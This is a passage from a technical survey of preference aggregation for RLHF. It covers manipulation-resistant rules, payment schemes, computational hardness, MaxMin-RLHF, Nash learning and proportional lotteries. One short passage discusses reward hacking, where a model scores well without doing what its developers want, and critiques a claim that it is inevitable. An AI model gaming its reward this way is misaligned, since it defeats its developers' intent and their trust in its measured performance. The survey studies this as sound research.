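The loss is smaller where people agree more, and none of these populations resembles the worst case. But the figures depend on the weights fitted to each person, and the last column shows how well such weights predict choices they weren't fitted to. For a sample of 200 Moral Machine participants, the average logistic loss on new choices was 1.005. A model that gave every option a 50% chance would have done better, with 0.693. Some of the apparent disagreement about trolley problems may therefore be estimation error. The fit also treats a more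 consistent annotator as caring more.

Random dictatorship, RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare all leave some Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose harm-bounded alignment, which maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under a coin toss. A developer could also let each person lose at most 5% of their maximum possible gain, or set the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once. The resulting policy also maximizes a weighted average of people's welfare, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the floor.

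On the Community Alignment dataset, this removed all harm beyond the chosen floor but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose. A few annotators caused most of the loss. Removing one of them from the data would make nearly everyone else better off, so a developer who adopts a floor has to decide how much the majority should give up for a handful of people with unusual preferences.

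Harm-bounded alignment gives people a reason to lie, because anyone who seems close to the floor gets extra weight. In the two-query example with Paul and two people like Rita, the policy with the highest average welfare has an impact of (0, 0.5), which leaves Paul at 0, exactly the floor. If he falsely claims to dislike warmth nine tenths as much as he likes detail, the policy wouldn't change without a floor. With a floor of zero, the impact must move to about (0.24, 0.26) to keep his reported welfare from falling below zero, and his true welfare rises from 0 to 0.24.

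### Making people pay for their influence

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that every strategyproof rule works like a menu, in which other people's reports determine the impacts available to a person and the rule gives that person their favourite. Payments add prices to the menu. The general theorem does not apply to rules with payments because people then care about money as well as the policy.

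A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant for the loss they impose on the others, which is the most value the others could have had without that participant minus the value they get from the chosen outcome. After the charge, a participant is left with everyone's total value minus an amount they can't affect. An honest report leads the rule to maximize that total, given what the others report, so honesty is best for the participant.

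*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the developer maximizes total value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward models are scaled, for example so that each group's favourite response is worth 1, which limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group that values some responses more than others, and values even the worst above zero, can always gain by understating that lowest value. If the lowest value is already zero, a profitable lie still nearly always exists.

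For example, a legal department values formal replies at 1 and friendly ones at 0.5. A sales department of the same size values formal replies at 0 and friendly ones at 1. The starting model is equally likely to give either kind of reply, and β is 0.5.

| Legal department's report | Chance of a formal reply | Value to the legal department | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 27% | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.593 |
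| Claims friendly replies are worth 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 |

Lying gets the department a model it likes better, but raises its charge by more than the improvement is worth. Unlike the standard formula, this charge includes the change in the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Groups can't gain by overstating their size either, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. With the usual KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can change a group's charge only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. Honesty remains nearly the best strategy when the developer's copies of the reward models contain small errors. If each copy is wrong by at most 0.01 on any response, a group of ten, to which the perfect model is worth 10, can gain at most 0.2 by misreporting its preferences.

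Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one test, the first group wanted harmless replies and the second wanted funny ones. When it paid nothing, the first group gained by overstating its size or its difference from the second group. With the charges, an honest report was the best of those they tried. They chose the final model from a finite set of blends of already trained models, without a full training run for every report.

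Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the same principle to individual annotators, who state a probability for each answer instead of picking one. Suppose one annotator gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while all the others give 0.2 and 0.8. A cautious rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 1/3 and 2/3. If the first annotator reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which is that annotator's true opinion, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues choose the result that is closest overall to everyone's reported opinions, and charge each annotator for moving it away from the others' opinions. They prove that each annotator then does best by reporting honestly.

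### Why payments are hard to use

Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF imposes no such costs. They suggest that a government could impose them through taxes, or a company by adjusting each annotator's pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues call financial incentives "often impractical" and designed their median method to avoid them.

One difficulty is that calculating a group's charge requires another training run, to find what the model would have been without that group. This is feasible for two departments but not for 2,387 annotators. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty, because those versions depend on the group's report. Or the developer can do a shorter run without the group, which preserves the guarantee but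 may produce a negative charge, meaning the developer has to pay the group.

The charges also protect only against people who lie alone. Of the five annotators in the earlier example, three get 1 from response A and 0.5 from B, while the other two get 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by 3.5 to 3. If all three supporters of A claim that B is worth nothing to them, A wins by 3 to 2. Each of the three gains 0.5 and pays no charge, because the other four annotators' reports total 2 for each response.

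Payment schemes also weight each preference by how much someone would pay for it, which favours richer people. The payment formula requires the objective to be a sum of people's values, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group.

Most paid annotators have little reason to steer the model, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than lying, and these charges don't address it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for getting honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. One, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such a bonus can encourage effort, but an annotator who cares about the final policy will still lie if lying is worth more to them than the bonus.

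### Which conditions real systems meet

Chatbots come closest to meeting the condition that utilities are weighted sums of features. The condition holds exactly for reward models that keep the network fixed and train only a final layer, provided the features capture everything people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested whether nonlinear utilities would change their results. Nonlinear utilities predicted choices better only in the kidney data, where treating them as linear reduced welfare by about 1%. The largest loss in any of the four datasets was 4%.

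The other conditions are harder to meet. The median method needs the possible replies to form a box, meaning that every combination of feature values is available, but a reply can't be both very short and very detailed. The method also fits separate weights for each person. The 2,387 Community Alignment annotators made about 57 comparisons each, which may be enough for 15 features but not for the thousands in a language model. Voting on each query requires two options, but a chatbot could answer a prompt with any text. If a developer narrows the choice to two candidates, the vote between them is strategyproof, but whoever selects the candidates gains much of the power over the result.

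Payments are most plausible when a few organisations commission a model together, since they have budgets, care about the result and are few enough to make the extra training runs feasible. Voting on each query suits systems that decide between two described cases, as in the kidney and food data. But a hospital or charity usually has more than two candidates, and people who can rank three or more in any order may again have a reason to lie.

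## What is hard to compute and what is not

Several of the remedies so far, such as payment rules and medians for each feature, take a lot of resources to run. The alignment trilemma groups all such demands under tractability, but they differ a great deal. Combining preferences that a developer already knows takes computing time, while learning those preferences takes feedback from people. Guarding against the worst possible input means searching through everything that could go wrong. An annotator who wants to steer the result has to find a lie that works, and developers would like to make that harder.

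A method is fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes worst-case complexity, the running time on the most difficult input of each size, so an NP-hard problem can still be easy on nearly every input in practice.

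### Combining known preferences

The standard Bradley–Terry fit is easy when the score is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−w·x)) to the loss, where w is the list of weights and x is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The curvature of this term in any direction v is

σ(w·x) · (1 − σ(w·x)) · (v·x)²,

which is never negative. The total loss is therefore convex: it has no false valleys, and an algorithm that keeps stepping downhill approaches the best possible fit. With 233,000 comparisons, about the size of the Community Alignment dataset, and 1,000 features, one step takes a few hundred million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. If training also changes the features, as it does in most large reward models, the loss is no longer convex and the guarantee disappears, though training usually works well anyway.

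Borda scores are even easier, since they only require adding up points. A thousand rankings of a thousand responses need a million additions.

The Kemeny ranking is harder. It is the ranking that contradicts as few individual judgements as possible, counting one judgement for each person and each pair. Take the 23 voters from the first section, for whom three voting methods gave three different winners. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. There are six possible rankings:

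| Ranking | Judgements contradicted, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 30 |
| C, A, B | 32 |
| C, B, A | 33 |
| A, B, C | 36 |
| B, A, C | 37 |
| A, C, B | 39 |

The Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. The Borda count gives C, B, A, which contradicts three more judgements than the Kemeny ranking does.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting Schemes for Which it can be Difficult to Tell who Won* that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. There are six ways to rank three responses, but about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to rank 20. The number of people hardly matters, because a computer only has to count the votes on each pair once.

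A computer can find the Kemeny ranking by working through subsets of the responses instead of every possible ordering. This works because the judgements that a response contradicts by taking the next place depend on which responses are above it, but not on their order. Twenty responses have about a million subsets. InstructGPT's annotators ranked at most nine responses at a time, which gives only 512 subsets, so the NP-hardness of the Kemeny rule makes no practical difference for rankings of that size.

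Much longer lists are manageable if the cycles are small. If every response in one group beats every response outside it by majority, the Kemeny ranking must put the whole group first, because moving the group to the top would reduce the contradictions between the two groups and leave those within each group unchanged. The developer can then rank each group separately. If 1,000 responses split into groups of at most 15, no group has more than 32,768 subsets. With no cycles, the majority ranking is the Kemeny ranking, since it contradicts only the minority on each pair and no ranking can do better.

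A developer who can't find the best ranking, the Kemeny ranking, can use the ranking of a randomly drawn annotator, which on average contradicts at most twice as many judgements. This bound holds because the number of pairs on which two annotators' rankings disagree is never more than the sum of the numbers on which each disagrees with the Kemeny ranking. For the 23 voters, the average is 33.2 contradicted judgements and the minimum is 30.

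In RLHF, finding the reward model weights that get the most comparisons right is NP-hard in general, because this is the Kemeny problem when each response has its own feature. Minimising the logistic loss instead avoids this difficulty by replacing the count of errors with a smooth, convex penalty. But the penalty also depends on how large the errors are, which is how the fitted model can rank a response below one that everyone likes less.

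### Choosing a short list

Serving people with different preferences can be NP-hard even when the developer knows exactly what everyone wants. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that shows people a few items from a longer list, from which each person picks one but makes mistakes. They describe these mistakes with the Mallows model, in which a person's ranking on a given occasion is a noisy copy of their true ranking, and each additional pair in the wrong order makes a copy less likely by a constant factor. People are therefore much more likely to confuse items that are close together in their true ranking than items that are far apart.

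Suppose there are four replies, numbered 1 to 4, and four equally common types of user, each of whom wants a different reply and gets nothing from the others. Users can't reliably tell the reply they want from the ones numbered just before or after it. If the system may show two replies, showing 1 and 3 gives the users who want either of them the right reply almost every time, so average welfare is nearly 0.5. Showing 1 and 2 gives the users who want either of them the right reply only about half the time, so average welfare is about 0.25.

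The proof builds the same situation from an arbitrary graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Each point stands for a reply and for the type of user who wants it, and a line means that the two types confuse each other's replies. In a user's true ranking, the confusable replies come just after the favourite, and the rest come last, below many filler replies. Suppose the graph has 100 points and the system may show ten replies. If there are ten points with no lines between them, showing those replies gives average welfare above 0.095. If there aren't, any ten replies include a confusable pair, and average welfare stays below 0.095. Finding the best list therefore reveals whether ten such points exist. Deciding whether they exist is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard when the graph and the number of points sought can both grow.

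This proof depends on the mistakes. If people always recognised the reply they wanted, and valued only that one, the system could show the most common favourites. A system that gives one reply also avoids the difficulty, because a developer who knows everyone's utilities can average them and pick the reply with the highest average.

Song and colleagues also write the problem as an integer program, a standard form for which good software exists, and solve it for 20 items and 720 types of people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 20 items form at most 184,756 lists of any one length, few enough to check one by one. Checking every list also works for larger collections when the lists are short. For example, there are about 166 million ways to choose three items from 1,000.

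A fairness requirement can make the problem easier. When each person values only one item, Song and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best algorithm among those that leave every type of person better off than choosing alone. This takes less computation than maximizing the average. The requirement rules out many candidates, because a fixed list that omits someone's favourite gives that person nothing.

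### Guarding against the worst case

Maximizing the welfare of the worst-off of several known groups is also easy to compute if the developer can list the possible responses. Each group's welfare is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses, so the problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. In the necklace example from the first section, the majority slightly prefers the long answer and the minority strongly prefers the short one. The best policy for the worse-off group gives the long answer 44% of the time, and both groups then have a utility of about 0.54.

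Guaranteeing that a neural network behaves well on every possible input is much harder. Suppose the input consists of yes-or-no features, and the network misbehaves only when they satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which a fairly small network can check. Finding a bad input then means solving the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. This supports the trilemma's conclusion about robustness better than the factor 2^d does, because that factor assumes a developer must check each context separately.

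This is still a worst-case argument about a network built to hide its fault. Real networks may be easier to check, or at least to attack. An attacker needs only one bad input and can quickly test each candidate, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to show that no bad input exists. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes a related argument that mathematical guarantees are both too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that do well on realistic data, and too optimistic, because methods that satisfy them can fail badly when the data change or people adapt.

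### The cost of reaching agreement

Better algorithms don't help if the developer lacks information. Nayebi asks how much information N agents, some human and some AI, must exchange to agree about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and different private information. They send messages and update their beliefs until, with high probability, every two agents' expected values for every objective differ by at most ε.

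Nayebi's most general lower bound says that in some cases any method needs on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With ten objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, leaving out the constant. The amount grows polynomially. It becomes exponential only if the number of objectives does, for example if every possible state needs an objective of its own.

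The agents' objectives are also unrelated. Each objective has its own set of states, so agreeing about one doesn't help the agents agree about the next. If a hundred objectives were different mixtures of five underlying concerns, the agents could agree on those five and derive the objectives from them.

The factor N² is doubtful. The proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, counts communication separately for each pair of agents, although one message can serve many pairs. Suppose eight billion people each hold a number and have to agree on the average to within 0.01. Each could send seven bits to a coordinator and get seven bits back, about 14 gigabytes in total. The formula gives about 53 billion gigabytes. This easy case can't refute a claim about the hardest case, but proving that claim requires an argument that allows for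 shared messages.

More importantly, the agents in the model all use the same function to score each state and disagree only about which state they are in, so their values don't conflict. Nayebi proves that they always reach agreement after enough messages, whereas two people with different values may understand each other perfectly and still want different things. The bound therefore applies to settling disagreements about facts, and the paper's abstract is wrong to present it as a bound on encoding "all human values".

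The upper bound on the number of messages, for agents with unlimited computing power, is of order

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, up to polynomial terms, for certain natural kinds of communication. Those terms are large. With ten agents, ten objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, the second one alone is 10^14, while the general lower bound is about 3,300 bits.

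The paper gives an example of agents with limited computing power in which two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances could take up to about 10^(10^13) steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This upper limit applies to one method, so it doesn't show that other methods would be slow.

The paper does give a lower bound for agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with probability ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start to resolve the difference. That is about a million samples for a one-in-a-million event, and the number grows exponentially with D if the event's probability shrinks exponentially with D.

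Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers want, is inevitable in large state spaces. This conclusion is too strong, because the result shows that random sampling can miss rare events, but not what a trained model will do in them. Nayebi's practical advice is sounder. Developers should look for dangerous cases directly instead of trying to cover everything evenly, and should begin with a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

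### Feedback that is wrong in rare contexts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that misleads the developer in a small share α of contexts. There are two possible worlds, whose correct answers differ only in those contexts, and the developer doesn't know which world is the real one. Choosing the wrong world's policy costs γ in average reward. Gaikwad's main theorem says that after n contexts, any method's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

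(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ),

where κ is about 8ε² and ε measures how far the annotators' choices in those contexts lean away from an even split.

The lower limit on the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of contexts grows, so the number needed to reduce it to a given fraction of γ grows only in proportion to 1/(αε²). The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim, in a summary published with the paper, that a developer needs "exponentially many samples". The summary's expression for that number, which Gaikwad gives as exp(n·α·ε²), is circular because n is itself the number of samples. Suppose the feedback misleads in 1% of contexts, and annotators there split 60 to 40, so that ε is 0.1. Reducing the lower limit to 1% of γ then takes about 4,000 contexts, or about 40,000 if the feedback misleads in only 0.1% of contexts.

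Gaikwad then assumes that the developer has an oracle, a tool that flags the misleading contexts. With these numbers, the developer would screen about 23,000 contexts and ask annotators about the roughly 230 that it flags to guarantee a loss below 1% of γ.

The setup has a problem, though, because its two worlds can produce exactly the same data. Suppose a rare kind of medical question has two possible replies. According to the paper's definition, annotators favour the better reply 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. If the first reply is better in the 60% world and the second is better in the 40% world, annotators choose the first reply 60% of the time in both. Neither more comparisons nor the oracle would then distinguish the two worlds.

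The proofs instead assume that the annotators' choices lean in opposite directions in the two worlds, so the majority is right in both and the feedback is noisy but not misleading. Gaikwad's bounds therefore apply to honest, noisy feedback in rare contexts, where a moderate amount of data can overcome the noise. But when annotators share a bias, the original definition implies that no amount of the same feedback can correct it. The developer then needs another kind of evidence, such as what happened to patients who followed the advice.

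### Finding a lie that works

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that in some population a voter can gain by lying, but the voter still has to work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed protecting elections by making this hard to do. They gave a voting rule that computes winners efficiently but makes it NP-hard for a voter to work out how to use their knowledge of everyone else's votes to manipulate the result. The rule is a variant of the Copeland rule that breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options each tied option has beaten.

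They also found that many standard rules, including the Borda count, offer no such protection. In the earlier example, Dora wanted A to win, and the other two annotators' rankings gave B 6 points, A 4, and C and D 1 each. She can find a lie by putting A first and then filling each place with whichever remaining response has the fewest points. This gives A, C, D, B, the lie she told before. If a ranking built this way doesn't make A win, no other ranking would.

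According to *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), Bartholdi and Orlin later proved a similar hardness result for instant runoff. But this kind of hardness requires many options. Four options have 24 rankings and six have 720, so a voter can try them all. In the paper's benchmark, a program tries every possible ballot to see whether a language model acting as a voter has missed a dishonest ballot that would have given it a better outcome.

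Even a long list of options gives little protection against manipulation in typical cases. NP-hardness only means that some elections are hard to manipulate, and voters may never face those. Theorists have since proved that if votes are random and the rule isn't close to one of the few strategyproof ones, the probability that a random lie succeeds falls only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. A computer that knows the other votes can therefore often find a lie that helps the voter by trying random ones.

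Lack of information probably protects against manipulation better than computational hardness does. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with three to six candidates, varying how much information the networks had about the other voters. The Borda count was comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard. NP-hardness can't explain the difference with so few candidates. A voter who knows little about the other votes can probably predict the effect of a lie more easily under the Borda count, where ranking a rival lower always reduces that rival's score.

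Annotators also know little about each other's answers, but they can benefit from some lies without that knowledge and without searching for the right lie. For example, when choices are noisy and a model decides between two responses at a time, exaggerating a preference always helps the annotator a little.

Computational hardness can even work against developers, who have to search for profitable lies to test a system. In auctions run by neural networks, researchers estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying, but their search can stop at a lie that isn't the best one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that such estimates can be too low, so a system that looks safe in testing may fail against a bidder who searches more thoroughly.

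### Costs that depend on structure

Finding Kemeny rankings and short lists is NP-hard in the worst case, but agreement or simple structure in people's preferences can remove the difficulty. For example, if an odd number of annotators have single-peaked preferences, majority votes produce no cycles, so a developer can find the Kemeny ranking of 1,000 responses by sorting them with about 10,000 majority votes. With such preferences, annotators also can't gain by lying under the median rule.

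The rarer a context is, the more data any method needs to learn about it directly. Less data is needed if the right behaviour there resembles the right behaviour elsewhere, because a model can then learn it from common contexts. But if all the annotators share a bias, a developer can't detect it by asking them more of the same questions, whatever structure people's preferences have. Both problems would remain even if a model served only one person, so neither comes from disagreement about values.

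## Systems that give more than one answer

Many of the impossibility results assume that people's conflicting preferences must be combined into one score for each response, or into one response that everybody gets. Developers can instead train several reward models, and the trained system can give different responses at different times or to different people. These methods avoid some of the results, usually by using more information about people or by giving up something that a single ranking provides.

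### A reward model for each group

Pooling everyone's comparisons distorts the preferences of small groups most. Suppose 80% of annotators choose a long response over a short one 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose the long one 20% of the time. A reward model fitted to all of them predicts the average, 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's rate and 56 points from the minority's. With two groups, the error for a group that makes up a share s of the annotators is (1 − s) times the difference between the two groups' rates.

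Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a lower bound for reward models that are weighted sums of features. With two groups, let ε be the difference between their win probabilities (0.7 in the example), and let D be an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector. The fitted weights then differ from the weights that would suit the group by at least

ε(1 − s) / (4D).

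The trained policy falls short of the group's own best policy by an amount that grows with the square of this distance and with 1/β². The printed theorem has ε(1 − s) unsquared, but the proof sketch leads to the square. With three or more groups, the bound covers a group only if its preferences are the furthest of any group's from those of some other group. It excludes moderate groups, which is reasonable because the average may suit them perfectly.

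Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because one policy can't be best for two groups that want different things. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, also produces a single policy, so it can't be best for both groups either, but it is designed to help whichever group is doing worst.

To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that person's choices most probable. It then refits each reward model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer must know which comparisons came from the same annotator and choose the number of groups in advance. During policy training, each update then raises the reward of the group with the lowest expected reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

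In a small experiment with GPT-2, a simulated majority of 80% wanted positive film reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can satisfy both preferences.

A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the part of annotators from two groups. These are the results for one pair of groups:

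| Method, and ratio of majority to minority in the data | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
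| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the minority is small, the single reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original. MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 15 points over the 10-to-1 model, and by 10 to 11 points for two other pairs of groups.

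But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the groups from an even mix of annotators, 30 from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on an even mix. Against that model, the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts.

The objective also ignores how big each group is. If 99% of people get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the remaining 1% get the reverse, the policy that does best for the worse-off group gives each response half the time. Average welfare is then 0.5, while always giving the first response would make it 0.99. The method needs a common zero point for people's rewards to tell which group is worse off, and comparisons don't provide one.

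### A game between two policies

Arrow's theorem requires a ranking, but each response in a Condorcet cycle loses a majority vote to another, so none of them clearly belongs first. A distribution over responses doesn't have to put any of them first. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats on average. Suppose two players each choose a distribution and draw one response from it. The public then votes between the two responses, and each player's payoff is the margin of victory or defeat. Since the game is the same for both players, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each has a strategy that never does worse than a tie on average, and such a strategy is a maximal lottery.

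In Condorcet's example, where two thirds prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the game is rock, paper, scissors, and the solution gives each response one third of the time. If the majorities in a cycle of three differ in size, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the 23 voters from the first section, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the lottery gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

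This lottery isn't strategyproof, because a voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. It also isn't monotonic, meaning that more support for a response can reduce the chance of getting it. Two of the 23 voters rank the responses C, B, A. If one of them claims to prefer A to B, A beats B by 3 votes instead of 1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 3/13, 7/13 and 3/13. Moving A up therefore lowers its chance from 27% to 23%, and raises the chance of C, that voter's favourite, from 9% to 23%.

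*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* notes that solving a linear program with one unknown for each response finds the lottery in polynomial time. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the developer needs an approximation.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The preference model can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't score responses individually. It also depends much less on which responses are in the training data. The policy learns by playing against a blend of itself and the starting model, with the preference model used to compare their responses. Munos and colleagues prove that, when the form of the policy is unrestricted, it converges to the solution of the game with the usual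 penalty included. The developer doesn't have to store earlier versions of the policy, which saves memory when each version is a large language model.

They also give an example in which the lottery is more stable than RLHF. Three types of people produce a cycle, and one type makes up 30.3% of the population instead of a third. RLHF without the penalty then always gives the same response, while the lottery gives two responses 34.8% of the time each and the third 30.3% of the time. If that type becomes slightly more common than the others, RLHF switches completely to a different response, but the lottery's probabilities hardly change.

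The stability disappears when there is no cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the maximal lottery always gives that response, and if 2% of people then switch to the other, it always gives that one instead. For the necklace prompt, it always gives the long answer that 70% prefer. A maximal lottery mixes responses only to resolve cycles, so without a cycle it never gives the response that a minority prefers.

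The lottery does have the best possible guarantee for average welfare. As mentioned earlier, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest that any rule can guarantee, about η/2 when people choose reliably (high η). A short argument shows why. Suppose someone gets utility u from the lottery's response and v from a rival response. That person's expected net vote for the rival is tanh(η(v − u)/2), where tanh is the logistic function rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Because tanh is steepest at zero and flattens further out, this is never less than

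tanh(η/2) · v − (η/2) · u.

No rival beats the lottery, so the average net vote for the rival is zero or less. The rival's average welfare is therefore at most (η/2)/tanh(η/2) times the lottery's. This factor is another form of the lower limit that applies to all rules.

The same argument applies when training penalizes moving away from the starting model. The solution of the game may then lose to policies that move further from the starting model than it does, but not to those that stay as close. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that the solution's distortion relative to those closer policies stays at about η/2 for any starting model and any penalty strength. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η in the same setting. They also note that exact copies of a response don't affect the other responses' chances, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

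### Giving each response its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the policy to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship does this exactly, by copying a randomly drawn person's first choice. But it requires people's first choices, which can't be determined from win probabilities, as an earlier section showed.

Kim and colleagues set four conditions for a rule that uses only win probabilities:

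- Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- A response that everyone prefers to another is at least as likely (unanimity).
- Each response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. α can depend on the population, and α = 1 is perfect proportionality.
- If a group lies about its preferences, its favourite's probability stays below a limit that depends on the group's size, and reaches 1 only if the group is the whole population.

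RLHF meets the first two, Nash learning meets only the second, and the rule that Kim and colleagues propose meets all four. Their rule calculates u, each response's lowest win probability against any rival, and the policy gives each response with probability proportional to its u. The share of people who rank a response first can be no higher than u, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to every rival.

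In the earlier example with five annotators, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Each response's lowest win probability against another response is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the shares of annotators who rank each first. The standard reward model ranks B first, and a maximal lottery always gives A.

The match isn't always exact. For the 23 voters, the lowest win probabilities are 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C:

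| | Share ranking it first | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 28% |
| B | 39% | 38% |
| C | 26% | 34% |

In general, each response gets at least 1/(sum of the u's) of its fair share. Here the sum is 29/23, so the minimum is 79%, which is what A gets.

Four of A's eight supporters rank C second. If these four claim to rank B second instead, C's lowest win probability falls to 6/23, and A's probability rises from 28% to 32%. The rule therefore isn't strategyproof, but no lie by A's supporters could push A above 35%, its fair share. The general limit is looser. A group with a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 55% for a tenth of the population.

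The bigger difficulty is the number of possible responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no rule that uses only win probabilities can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its fair share in all populations. With 20 responses that is a tenth, and for free text it is almost nothing. The definition of proportionality also counts only first choices, so a compromise that everybody ranks second has a fair share of zero, even if people like it almost as much as their favourites.

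They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs:

| | Share of votes won against a random film | Lowest fraction of its fair share that any film got | Average gain in probability from a group's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 | 0.061 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 | 0.012 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 | – |
| Sharpened version of the rule | – | – | 0.0009 |

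The proportional rule wins fewer votes because it keeps recommending films that only a minority likes, as Kim and colleagues designed it to do. No rule can meet the proportionality condition and also always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing the winner gives every other response a probability of zero. A developer can compromise by multiplying each u by exp(t · u) before computing the probabilities. The last row of the table uses t = 1. As t grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

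The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to name a favourite colour for a simulated population of 1,000 people and 10 colours. The worst-served colour got 9% of its fair share, compared with zero under DPO. On a dataset of ordinary instructions, the worst-served group got 14% of its fair share when groups wanted different levels of expertise, compared with 13% under DPO, and 50% when they wanted different styles, compared with 38%. The last two comparisons rely on GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer suits, which Kim and colleagues accept adds noise.

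### A panel of reward models

A developer can also represent the population's disagreements with several reward models that disagree with one another. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a panel of such models and give each one a weight. The panel is calibrated if the weighted share of models that prefer one response to another equals the share of people who do. For the necklace prompt, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer the long answer.

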